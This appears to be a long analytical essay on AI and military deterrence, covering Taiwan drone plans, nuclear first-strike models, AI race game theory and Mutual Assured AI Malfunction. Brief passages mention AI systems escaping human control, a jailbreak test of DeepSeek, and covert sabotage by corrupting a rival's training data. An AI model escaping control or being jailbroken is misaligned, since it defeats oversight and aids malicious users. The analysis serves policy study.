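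Ruzic (2026), in *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, offers a different argument, that having fewer resources can itself be an advantage. Russia's Lancet drone costs $30,000 to $35,000 and often destroys equipment worth millions, even though sanctions limit Russia's access to Western components. Ruzic argues that such constraints forced Russia to build cheaply, accept technical risks and make changes within weeks, while American programmes typically take five to ten years. Ruzic therefore attributes the American problem to slow institutions rather than inferior technology.

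The evidence for Ruzic's conclusion is mixed. The Lancet's 77.7% hit rate is Russia's own figure, and Ruzic acknowledges that Russian secrecy makes failures hard to verify. Russia is also stronger than Ukraine overall, and it has smuggled in American Nvidia components to guide its drones. The Lancet is therefore evidence that a military can adapt under sanctions, but not that it would do well without AI.

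If AI favours weaker sides, a country that falls behind in frontier models has less reason to fear immediate defeat, but the leader also gains less security from being ahead. For a smaller democracy such as Taiwan, cheap interceptors and help fixing software might then be worth more than extending the American lead over China by another few months.

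## Whether AI-enabled forces deter attack

A country whose AI could defeat an invasion may still fail to prevent one, because the attacker acts on what it believes before the war starts. The argument that AI companies should support military deterrence therefore depends on AI changing a rival government's decision, as well as working in battle. No public evidence shows that a frontier model has deterred an attack, and such evidence would be hard to find because a government can have many reasons for not starting a war. Analysts can still work out when AI would change an attacker's decision and examine whether those conditions hold for Taiwan.

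### The attacker's decision

George's model of deterrence depends on the chance that the defender retaliates, which suits deterrence by punishment. For deterrence by denial, it is more useful to start from the attacker's chance of success. An attacker that weighs gains against losses will attack if

p × V − C > S

where p now stands for the attacker's believed chance of success, V for the value of the prize, C for the cost of attacking, and S for the value of not attacking.

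Suppose the prize is worth 100 to the attacker, an attack brings losses of 40 whether or not it succeeds, and not attacking is worth 0. If the probability of success, p, is 0.6, attacking is worth 20, so the attacker goes ahead. If the defender's AI cuts p to 0.35, attacking is worth −5 and deterrence holds. The break-even point is 0.4, so an equally large cut from 0.9 to 0.65 would make the attack less attractive but would not prevent it.

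The defender can also increase the losses the attacker would suffer. With p at 0.6, those losses would have to exceed 60 to deter the attacker, but if the defender also cut p to 0.5, any losses above 50 would be enough.

In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the defence scholar Karl Mueller points out that a government compares attacking with its other options, which may be bad. He cites Japan in 1941, which started a disastrous war out of strategic desperation. If S is −10 because a government expects to lose 10 by waiting, an attack worth −5 is the better choice. A very large American lead in AI could therefore discourage a Chinese attack by lowering p, but it might also encourage one by lowering S, because Chinese leaders might fear what the United States would do with the lead.

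### Secret capabilities and the motive to strike early

Suppose the defender's AI has cut the attacker's true chance of success to 0.35, but the defender has kept it secret. The attacker still believes its chance is 0.6, so it attacks and probably loses. The AI has made the defender more likely to win the war but has not prevented it.

Secrecy is a particular problem with AI. A rival can count ships and missile launchers from space, but it may not notice when an intelligence agency starts analysing its existing data with a better model. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, makes this point on the 80,000 Hours podcast.

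Showing a capability can also weaken it. If a military demonstrates that it can break into an enemy's air defence network, the enemy will look for the flaw and fix it. In the example, the demonstration is worthwhile if the attacker's countermeasures raise p only from 0.35 to 0.38. If they raise it to 0.45, attacking is worthwhile again, and the defender has revealed its capability without deterring the attack.

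One partial solution is to show a general ability and hide the details. For example, Anthropic's published tests of Mythos Preview showed other governments what an American model could do without revealing which flaws the NSA knows about. However, an attacker may discount a general reputation for good AI because it is little help in predicting how a particular battle would go.

An attacker that knows about a new capability in advance may have a reason to strike before it arrives. Suppose p is 0.6 today and the attacker expects it to rise to 0.8 next year. Attacking now is worth 20 and attacking next year would be worth 40, so the attacker waits. If it learns that the defender's new AI will instead cut p to 0.35 next year, waiting is worth nothing and it should attack now, even though today's military balance is unchanged.

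| Situation | Believed p | Value of attacking now | Value of not attacking now | Decision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Defender has no AI-enabled defence | 0.60 | 20 | 0 | Attack |
| Defence works and the attacker knows it | 0.35 | −5 | 0 | Do not attack |
| Defence works but is secret | 0.60 | 20 | 0 | Attack |
| Attacker expects p to rise to 0.80 | 0.60 | 20 | 40 | Wait |
| Attacker expects p to fall to 0.35 | 0.60 | 20 | 0 | Attack now |
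| Attacker fears the results of waiting | 0.35 | −5 | −10 | Attack |

A defender has to choose when to reveal a capability. Announcing its plans early gives the attacker a reason to strike before the capability is ready, but keeping them secret means the capability can't deter an attack until then.

### Taiwan

The United States announced its plans for defending Taiwan with uncrewed systems in August 2023. That month, its Pacific command began to describe a future battle in the Taiwan Strait as a "Hellscape", and the Pentagon unveiled Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap, expendable drones within two years.

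Admiral Samuel Paparo, who leads the Pacific command, described the aim in December 2025 as a "denial defense". According to GovCIO Media's *U.S. Faces New Era of AI-Driven Conflict with China*, he wants to make China's losses in any assault on the first island chain, which includes Taiwan, prohibitively high. Uncrewed systems would disrupt the assault before the United States had to commit large numbers of troops. In the formula, they would lower p and raise C.

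There are good reasons to think AI-enabled forces could deter attack. The political scientist James Fearon, who also contributed to Kreps and colleagues' collection, expects AI to favour defenders in conventional war because it improves targeting and attackers have to expose themselves as they advance. He also expects AI-assisted hacking to make commanders less confident in any complex operation, since they could not be sure whether an enemy was inside their networks. An invasion across the sea is very complex, so that doubt could help deter one even if the United States never revealed a particular exploit. But Fearon notes that better targeting might also help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan.

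Replicator has delivered much less than the Pentagon promised. The Washington Times (2025) reports that it seems to have fielded hundreds of systems by its August 2025 deadline, though the exact number is classified. Responsible Statecraft, an online magazine critical of American military policy, attributes the same finding to the Congressional Research Service. T.S. Allen, a former director of the programme, told a Brookings event that there were "thousands more on contract", according to DefenseScoop (2025). The Pentagon has since moved the programme to a new group within its Special Operations Command. Supporters say Replicator achieved the more important goal of changing how the Pentagon buys such systems.

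Asia Times, summarising a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that hardware was unreliable, production was slow or costly, and software failed to coordinate drones from different manufacturers. A frontier AI lab might help with the software, but it could do much less about the hardware and production.

Production has since grown, but not mainly for Taiwan. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Unit Delivers Over 25,000 Drones and Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* (2026) covers deliveries to the American command for the Middle East. More than 24,000 of the systems were for defence against drones. The rest included about 1,300 attack drones and 100 uncrewed boats and submarines, which are closer to what Paparo's plan requires. In September the Pentagon announced an Autonomous Warfare Command (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). The Pentagon plans to buy about 60,000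 small drones from the winners of a recent competition (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*). Short-range drones can help Taiwan only if they are already nearby when the fighting starts.

Whether the US drone plan deters China depends on what Chinese leaders think of it. Easton (2026), in *Crossing a Hellscape*, a study for the US Naval War College, finds that Chinese officials and military media have publicly mocked the plan. China's main military media outlet called the United States a "paper tiger" and suggested that Taiwan's defenders would all be dead before American help arrived. Many Chinese military experts take the plan more seriously and expect large numbers of cheap drones to be very important in future wars. They recommend responses such as laser weapons on ships, better electronic warfare, and attacks on American supply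 lines. Easton concludes that the Chinese authorities find the ideas disquieting but are "probably not convinced these efforts have succeeded", roughly as one would expect after the programme missed its publicly announced target.

China has also been trying to raise its chance of success. *The Risks of Downplaying China's Military* (Shugart, 2026) describes civilian ferries modified to launch amphibious vehicles, equipment for landing forces without a port, dozens of hardened air bases, and a fast-growing missile force. *China's Confidence It Can Take Taiwan Is Growing* (Altman, 2026) reports that Paparo said in December 2026 that China was becoming more confident it could take Taiwan. Paparo has a reason to stress the threat when he asks for money, but his assessment also counts against his own programme. If American drones and AI have lowered China's chance of success, other changes seem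 to have raised it by more.

Paparo also said that China had prepared for a "war of necessity" and now wanted to be ready for a "war of choice". A war of necessity is one that Beijing would fight even with poor chances, because not fighting seemed worse. Drones and AI are better suited to deterring a war of choice, because they can change p and C but do little to make peace more acceptable to Beijing.

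China did not attack during the two years between Replicator's announcement and its deadline. This is weak evidence that China has little motive to strike early, because its leaders may not have believed the drones would arrive. That motive could grow if the United States starts delivering drones to the Pacific in large numbers, though it would be smaller if many were already in place before China noticed. Blanchard (2026) reports in *Taiwan needs a ‘hornet’s nest’ of drones to deter conflict* that an American diplomat urged Taiwan in July 2026 to build its own "hornet's nest" of drones.

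### Cheap, deniable and minor attacks

AI-enabled forces are more likely to deter an invasion than to deter the many other attacks that are cheap, hard to trace, or too small to justify a war. An invasion is expensive, and everyone would know who had launched it.

Mueller points out that deterrence by denial works only if attacking is costly. If an attack costs little, an attacker has little reason not to try, even when success is very unlikely. Suppose breaking into a network is worth 10 to a hacker and each attempt costs 0.1. If AI helps the defender cut the hacker's success rate from 50% to 5%, it prevents nine-tenths of the harm. But each attempt still gains the hacker 0.4 on average after costs, so the hacker keeps trying. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, has described China's use of AI agents for hacking as "almost cost free".

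The threat of punishment could deter attacks that defences alone do not, but the defender has to know whom to punish. Suppose the hacker would lose 5 if the defender retaliated. With a 5% success rate, a chance of retaliation above 8% is enough to deter the hacker, but with a 50% success rate it would have to be above 98%. Good defences therefore make the threat of punishment more effective, because they reduce the hacker's expected gain and so a smaller chance of retaliation can outweigh it.

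AI companies can help trace attacks because they can see how hackers use their models. But before retaliating, a government would probably want more evidence than Anthropic published about the 2025 espionage campaign. Mueller notes that an attacker who expects to stay hidden may be very hard to deter with threats, although attacks small enough to hide tend to do less damage.

Knowing who is responsible for an attack is not always enough to deter it. Mueller is certain that some attacks are too limited to bring a nuclear response, but nobody can say in advance exactly where that threshold lies. A government can announce a red line to make its threats more credible, but an opponent can then safely do anything short of it. Paparo says China is "ever testing the gray zone", meaning hostile acts that fall short of war. Better AI might detect these acts sooner, but political leaders would still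 have to decide which ones were worth a confrontation.

Small groups are harder still to deter, because they may have no territory to lose and may value destruction for its own sake. Fearon expects that advanced AI's most worrying effect on national security will be to give individuals and small groups access to biological, chemical and other weapons of mass destruction. He is slightly less worried about states, because they have to fear retaliation and the infection of their own people. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), a paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory, adds the possibility of an AI system outside human control, which might be impossible to deter or threaten.

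Generous and colleagues discuss defending against such threats with rapid medical countermeasures, stronger efforts to stop the spread of weapons, and safeguards that prevent AI models from helping to make them. They are unsure how well any of these would work, since people can often get around safeguards and open models are not far behind the most advanced ones. AI companies are responsible for the safeguards on their own models whether or not they supply the military, so this contribution to security does not depend on the argument for supporting military deterrence.

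### Nuclear deterrence under advanced AI

Nuclear weapons may already prevent the wars that matter most. A nuclear-armed country can destroy an invader's cities without first defeating its army, however good the invader's AI is. Fearon cites North Korea, which has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy. Without nuclear weapons or a strong ally, it would be nearly helpless against a determined great power, but its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. He compares conventional wars to wrestling matches, which the stronger side tends to win, and crises between nuclear powers to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weaker side can therefore prevail in a nuclear crisis if it cares more about the outcome.

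Amodei replies that submarines, warning satellites and the weapons' operators might be vulnerable to powerful AI. He agrees that nuclear-armed democracies should make their forces more secure, but says they should not assume this will solve the problem, because nobody knows what powerful AI could do or which defences would work against it.

To see how much AI would have to achieve, consider a country that might try to destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons in a first strike. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives the value of the prize at which the attacker is indifferent between striking and waiting:

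V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

where π is the chance that the strike destroys every weapon, D is the damage from retaliation if it does not, and I is a cost the attacker pays either way. If the prize is worth 100, the fixed cost is 40, and retaliation would cost 1,000, the strike pays only if π is above about 94.5%. If retaliation would cost 10,000, π has to be above 99.4%.

A 94.5% chance of overall success is hard to reach when there are many targets. Suppose the attacker has to destroy 200 targets and has a 99% chance against each. If the results are independent, the chance of destroying all 200 is only 13%. To reach 94.5%, the attacker would need about a 99.97% chance against each. Fearon adds that nobody could test such a strike in advance, so even a very capable AI could not reliably estimate the strike's chance of success.

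#### Submarines, warning systems and operators

Winter-Levy explains that submarines are hard to find because seawater blocks radar, only low-frequency sound travels far in it, and the ocean is noisy. Submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. AI could help find them by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites that look for wakes on the surface. But the country whose submarines are being hunted could jam the sensors or play recordings of submarines underwater as decoys. A single submarine might carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing one could be catastrophic for an attacker. Winter-Levy cites a study in which Tom Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years.

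An attack on warning satellites might delay retaliation, but it would not destroy the weapons. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official who took part in the same interview, notes that British submarines carry a letter that may tell their commanders what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system to trigger retaliation if its leaders were killed. Testing malware on a rival's nuclear command network would also risk discovery, which could start a war.

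Specialists find Amodei's point about AI influencing nuclear operators the hardest part of his reply to answer. Fearon admits he does not know what a country could do if AI could quickly brainwash or blackmail its officers, but he considers this unlikely. He adds that if it happened, nuclear weapons might not be among the country's five biggest problems.

#### The case that a large lead could break deterrence

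Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that cost, rather than physics, has prevented a successful nuclear first strike. By the mid-2030s, AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper for the country that leads in AI. The leader could then afford large networks of radar and laser satellites to find submarines, underwater drones to follow them, and tens of thousands of interceptors in space to stop any missiles that survived the strike. A country with weaker AI could build more weapons in response, but it would spend more on each weapon than the leader would spend to defeat it.

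Pimpale's figures do not fully support this forecast. Research and administration account for roughly half to 70% of spending at the two rocket companies in the article. If AI made all of that work free and production costs stayed the same, total costs would fall to between a third and a half of their present level, not to a tenth. Pimpale also expects components to become cheaper, because much of their price pays for design and testing. But in the article's main example, the balance changes when the price of an interceptor falls from $10 million to $100,000, against a $1 million missile. That is a hundredfold fall, and a tenfold fall would only make the two prices equal.

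The defender also has cheap countermeasures, such as hiding mobile missile launchers under netting or among decoys. Fearon mentions a suggestion that submarines could patrol Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, where enemy underwater drones would have great difficulty following them. If missile defences became nearly perfect, a country could smuggle nuclear weapons into its rival's territory instead.

Much depends on whether AI improves faster than these responses. Winter-Levy thinks very rapid progress could open dangerous periods in which one side's forces are vulnerable, although armed forces would need time to test and adopt new systems. Generous and colleagues worry more about the defender's delays. The United States began building the first of its new missile submarines in 2020 and should finish it in 2031, and even modest changes to warheads typically take a decade. Generous and colleagues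 would rather prepare many different ways to retaliate than rely on improving the existing ones.

A first strike might also look attractive even if it would not destroy all of an enemy's nuclear weapons. Winter-Levy describes a long debate over whether destroying 90% of them would be useful. Most academic specialists think the remaining 10% would still do unacceptable damage, but American policy has long assumed that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. Under that assumption, AI could weaken nuclear deterrence well before it made a perfect strike possible.

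Retired general Jack Shanahan warns in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that AI able to locate submarines reliably could erode a country's confidence that it could retaliate. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) add in *Against racing to AGI* that the mere impression that a rival has such AI might be enough to erode that confidence. The damage could therefore begin before any rival has the technology. A frightened government might disperse its weapons or let junior officers launch them. Both measures make retaliation more certain but also make accidents more likely.

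The specialists make a strong case that a modest AI lead would not let China conquer a nuclear-armed United States. Their case is weaker if AI advances extremely quickly, which Lalwani agrees could change the conclusion. Amodei's precautionary argument is therefore a reason to protect nuclear forces and watch for sudden progress in AI.

#### Why this does not settle the question of Taiwan

Nuclear weapons protect the country that owns them much better than they protect other countries. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, point out that American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because Americans did not have enough at stake to risk a Russian nuclear strike. They expect that a United States that lost the AI race could still defend its own territory but would be less able to use force elsewhere, for example against Chinese expansion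 in the South China Sea.

Taiwan has no nuclear weapons, and an American threat to use them on its behalf might not be credible. Conventional forces therefore matter more there, and so does any advantage that AI gives them. The objection from nuclear deterrence is much stronger against Amodei's worst case, in which a country uses AI to conquer a nuclear power, than against using AI to help protect Taiwan.

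### What frontier labs add

Beijing's chance of success depends partly on whether the United States fights. Suppose Chinese leaders think they would have an 80% chance of taking Taiwan if the United States stayed out and a 30% chance if it fought. If they think it is 40% likely to fight, their overall p is

0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.6

which is the figure in the first example. If they became 90% sure that the United States would fight, p would fall to 0.35 without any change in its weapons or AI. But if they remained only 40% sure, even AI that made American forces unbeatable would lower p only to 0.48, which is still above the break-even point of 0.4. American AI cannot deter an attacker who expects America to stay at home.

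Taiwan's own AI and drones would help whether or not the United States fought. If they cut China's chances of success from 80% to 50% without American intervention, and from 30% to 20% with it, China's overall chance of success, p, would be 0.38. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why it matters who has the AI as well as how good it is.

Drones and munitions sink ships and shoot down aircraft, and an attacker can see many of them. Alliances affect whether other countries will fight and from which bases. Frontier labs can contribute better warning of an attack, faster planning, software to coordinate drones, and fixes for flaws in military and civilian networks. Most of these contributions make existing forces more effective, so they help little if those forces are too small or too far away.

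Help with cyber defence depends less on factories than other kinds of military help do. Amodei considers defending Taiwan against cyberattacks an especially high priority, and a lab could begin to help using the models it already has. If China planned to open an invasion by disabling Taiwan's communications and power, more secure networks would make the invasion less likely to succeed. To deter the invasion, Taiwan would also have to convince Beijing that the networks were secure, without revealing which weaknesses remained.

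## Arms racing and the alternatives to it

If American labs help build forces that deter China, China may respond by building more of its own. Both countries could then spend more and take greater risks with AI without becoming any safer. Critics consider this a serious drawback of helping. Some would rather rely on threats of sabotage or on international agreements, but Amodei sees no alternative to arming democracies with AI.

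### The security dilemma

Political scientists call this problem a security dilemma. One state takes steps to make itself safer, and another feels less safe and responds in kind. Robert Jervis published the standard analysis in 1978. The dilemma can arise even if neither state wants a war, because each can see some of the other's weapons but not its intentions. Even a government that trusts its rival today has to consider who might govern that rival in ten years.

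Jervis argued that the security dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when states cannot tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. A minefield off a country's own beaches worries its neighbours very little. Defensive and offensive uses of AI are much harder to tell apart. A model that finds software flaws is useful for both, and software that directs drones against an invasion fleet could also direct them against the ports the fleet sailed from. Whether AI favours attack over defence is less clear, and may differ between conventional war and hacking.

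*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that tests of AI's capabilities are also imprecise, so two governments could assess the same balance of power differently and each enter a war expecting to win.

Statements about a country's aims can make the security dilemma worse. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) quotes a 2024 essay in which Amodei wanted democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", leading to an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. According to the paper, such arguments give China and Russia clear reason to worry about their security. A narrower aim, such as helping Taiwan sink an invasion fleet, would be less threatening, although Beijing would object to that too. The security dilemma is therefore a stronger objection to seeking superiority than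 to deterrence by denial.

### A model of a race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, used game theory to work out how much safety competing AI developers would give up. Their model has these variables:

- n is the number of teams trying to build the first transformative AI.
- c is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and µ. A larger µ means that skill matters more and risk-taking matters less.
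- s is the level of safety precautions that a team chooses, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).
- e is the enmity between teams, from 0 (a team does not mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

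When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the equilibrium is

s = µ / (en)

or complete safety if µ is at least as large as en. With two teams, µ = 1 and e = 1, this gives s = 0.5 and a 50% chance of disaster.

The teams settle there because a small cut in precautions no longer benefits either of them. A team that lowers s by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by 0.01, and winning is worth 0.5 more to it than losing, so it gains 0.005. But it already had a 50% chance of winning, and a win now carries an extra 0.01 risk of disaster, which lowers its expected payoff by the same 0.005. If both teams had started at s = 0.8, the gain would have been 0.008 and the loss still 0.005, so each would have had a reason to cut its precautions.

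Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that more information makes a disaster more likely, because weak teams take bigger risks when each team knows its own capability. In the two-team case, a team with capability c chooses a level of precautions s = c/2. The winner's capability averages 2/3, so its precautions average 1/3 and the chance of disaster is 67%.

If every team's capability is public, the leader takes only as many precautions as it can without making it worthwhile for the second team to overtake it by taking more risk. This gives

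s = Δ / e

up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is the leader's margin over the second team. The table shows the chance of disaster in the two-team case and three variations on it.

| Case | No capabilities known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Two teams, µ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Enmity halved (e = 0.5) | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Skill more important (µ = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
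| Five teams | 80% | 83% | 83% |

When capabilities are public, doubling the lead and halving the enmity have the same effect on the leader's precautions. A government that extends its lead in ways that make its rival more hostile could therefore lose some or all of the safety benefit.

The finding on information complicates deterrence, because a military capability can deter only an adversary that knows about it. Published test results might discourage an attack, but a rival's labs might also use them to judge how much risk they have to take to catch up. Secrecy, however, makes it harder to build the trust that an agreement requires.

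The percentages depend on arbitrary inputs, so they are not forecasts. The model also ends when the first AI appears, which fits a sudden leap to transformative AI better than an open-ended competition. Unlike governments, the model's teams cannot sabotage one another, go to war or sign a treaty.

### Whether racing defeats its own purpose

Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence (AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks) would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage. They argue that, if so, racing to build it is extremely dangerous even for the country in front.

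A rival that expected the leader to gain such an advantage would have a reason to strike early. Espionage might remove this reason by letting China keep up with American research, but the United States would then lose its lead. Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the United States could avoid a serious risk of war, and reject each. Its adversaries might not understand the stakes, but then they would not be racing. It might hide the project, but energy use, supply chains and researchers' activities would probably reveal it. Or its adversaries might expect to win, but then the race would be too close to leave any time for safety.

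A decisive advantage also depends on very rapid progress in AI, which would leave developers little time to learn how to control it. Losing control of an AI that could defeat any army would be catastrophic. Even if the developers kept control, the few people in charge of the project would have a decisive advantage over everyone else in their own country. That would make a coup much easier, so an American project could destroy the democracy its supporters wanted to protect.

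An example in the same paper shows why a government might race anyway. The government sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it does not. If it considers both outcomes equally bad, it should build one. But if an agreement cut the chance of China building one to 5%, it should hold back. The decision depends on what the rival is likely to do, which the government can influence.

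Advocates of racing often treat the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman consider it a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does too. *Against racing to AGI*, by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, starts from the prisoner's dilemma but lowers the value of a mutual race, because it increases the risk of catastrophe, and the value of racing alone, because a lead might not bring domination. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as good as the most competent humans in every cognitive field.) The table shows how much each outcome is worth to one country.

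| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | After the two changes | Trust dilemma |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Both countries hold back | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| It races alone | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| It holds back alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the trust dilemma, a country should hold back if it sees more than a one in nine chance that the other will hold back. But with Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's changes, racing is still at least as good as holding back if the rival holds back, and better if the rival races. Their argument therefore also depends on their claim that when a country races, its rival becomes more likely to race. The numbers are only a ranking of the outcomes, and someone who expects a decisive advantage from winning would rank them differently.

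Their argument about safety research does not depend on the rankings. Much of this research tests for dangerous behaviour, but a warning is of little use to a lab under too much competitive pressure to stop. If a race doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next one replaces it. Even if researchers learned to make AI do what its developers intend, whoever controlled it could still misuse it, and a country could still start a war to stop a rival's project.

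Rendall and colleagues warn that the United States could lose the race, provoke a war, or help create AI that nobody controls. They are more doubtful than Katzke and Futerman that a rival would attack early. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine a country going to war with a nuclear power over apparently harmless computing. But they think leaders might accept the danger if they saw the other side's AI rapidly improving itself. They also expect a race to raise the risk of war in a crisis over Taiwan, which makes much of the world's supply of advanced chips.

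They also question whether China is trying to win a race to superintelligence. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who finds that this story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Technology companies do much of the lobbying and have an interest in competitive policies. There is some evidence that China is racing. Alibaba's chief executive has announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion in investment (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*). This is a company's plan rather than a government programme, but companies, not the government, are leading the American effort too.

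All of these arguments concern a race to AI powerful enough to dominate other countries. Katzke and Futerman say the United States can pursue a general technological advantage without entering such a race. A lab that helps fix flaws in Taiwan's networks, or supplies an existing model to intelligence analysts, is not necessarily joining one. The arguments are much stronger against Amodei's larger aim of having democracies outclass and contain autocracies.

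### Whether a large lead buys time for safety

Anthropic agrees that racing can be dangerous, but argues that a large American lead would reduce the danger. If Chinese labs are close behind, it says, American labs will feel pressure to release models without prudent safety measures, and governments will be reluctant to regulate. A lead of 12 to 24 months would give democracies "breathing room" to set rules.

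The race model supports this claim in part. When capabilities are public and enmity is at its maximum, raising the leader's margin from 0.2 to 0.8 raises its precautions from 0.2 to 0.8 and cuts the risk of disaster from 80% to 20%. Roussel and colleagues, some of whom work for an institute that campaigns for a moratorium on superintelligence, extend the model to let a country pause completely and to let a disaster be worse than losing to a rival. They too find that the temptation to race is greatest when two countries are level.

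But they also describe situations in which the leader pauses and the country behind it races. Suppose the leader has a 90% chance of winning if both countries make the same choice, but the other country can raise its own chance from 10% to 30% by racing alone. Suppose also that a country that wins by racing has a 15% chance of causing a disaster, the figure that Roussel and colleagues use. If losing without a disaster is worth nothing, and a disaster is between about 0.6 and 3.4 times as bad as a win is good, the leader does best to pause and the other country does best to race. The lead then reduces the overall chance of disaster to 4.5%, compared with 15% if both raced, but the leader cannot eliminate the remaining risk alone.

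A lab's precautions also depend on its nearest competitor, which for Anthropic is another American company. Even if Chinese labs were two years behind, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could rush to beat one another. They would gain time for safety only if they agreed to slow down together or the American government required it.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States could "cash in" part of a healthy lead to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the government would do so, because the Trump administration has sought global dominance in AI while showing little concern about whether superintelligence would share human aims. They also ask why China would let the lead grow without attacking. Their first objection is a little weaker now that Washington has begun to discuss the risks of advanced AI with Beijing.

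Anthropic also wants a lead because it considers Chinese labs less careful. It reports that, as of 2025, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety test results, and none had published results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) risks. It also cites a CAISI test that used a common jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards. DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American reference models. An April 2026 assessment found that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 was far less likely than American frontier models to refuse requests related to CBRN weapons.

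These large differences matter more because Chinese labs often release open-weight models, from which users can remove any safeguards. But the DeepSeek test measured protection against malicious users, not whether developers could lose control of an AI, which is the main danger in the race models. It also covered only one Chinese model, from 2025.

The test also does not show that a longer American lead would make Chinese labs more careful. In the race model, a team that knows only its own capability takes fewer precautions the weaker it is, so pushing Chinese labs further behind could make them less careful. A malicious user could also do serious harm with an open-weight model a year behind the frontier. Anthropic's evidence is still a good reason to want better safety practice in China.

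### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that countries need not win an AI race to prevent one another from dominating the world through AI. It calls this idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stalemate in which each side can destroy the other even after suffering a surprise attack.

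A country close to building superintelligence threatens its rivals whether it keeps control of the AI or loses it. The rivals will therefore sabotage the project before it succeeds. If every country expects this, none has much reason to try. MAIM is a form of deterrence by denial, because the country expects its project to fail. The sabotage could escalate in five steps:

1. **Espionage.** Intelligence agencies read developers' messages and find out how and where a project is running.
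2. **Covert sabotage.** Insiders or hackers corrupt the training data or the model so that it performs poorly. The developers may blame an ordinary fault.
3. **Open cyberattacks.** Hackers disable a data centre's cooling system or a nearby power plant.
4. **Physical attacks.** A country strikes data centres or the power plants that supply them.
5. **Wider hostilities.** A country threatens or attacks targets unrelated to AI.

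Hendrycks and colleagues say that MAIM already describes the situation between the leading AI powers, because AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage and hard to protect. Data centres above ground have no defence against hypersonic missiles. Building one underground could take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and it would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff.

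They nevertheless think governments would need to maintain the standoff. In their view, governments should make clear how they would escalate, improve their ability to sabotage AI projects without missiles, and build large data centres far from cities. Governments should also agree not to fortify data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences. Inspections could help them tell dangerous projects from ordinary AI services and avoid attacking the wrong ones.

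Several analysts have questioned whether MAIM would work. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, has proposed changes it would need to meet the conditions for deterrence. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the research organisation RAND have written about its stability. Rendall and colleagues cite these analysts in the debate over whether cyberattacks could stop a rival's programme. They cite Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, who wrote the essay *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, for doubting that a country would go to war with a nuclear power over AI.

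Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain how MAIM could become unstable. Labs could use AI to find and fix their security flaws until covert sabotage became very difficult. Even in wars, countries with strong cyber forces have rarely caused severe, targeted damage by hacking. If missiles were the only means of sabotage left, the threat would be much more dangerous. A government might bomb a data centre because it wrongly believed a rival was training its best model there, and the response could lead to nuclear war.

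It would also be hard to decide when to attack. AI improves gradually, and nobody knows which training run would produce a superintelligence. A government that waits for certainty may act too late, but if it acts early it may attack an ordinary commercial project. MAIM requires leaders to agree that superintelligence is a danger, because a leader who thinks it is unrealistic will not expect anyone to bomb a data centre to prevent it.

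Even if the threats worked, they might not work for long. Better algorithms and chips should eventually let developers build advanced AI without huge data centres that a rival can find. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore think MAIM could slow development for a while but not stop it permanently. They cannot tell whether MAIM would carry a higher risk of nuclear war than a race.

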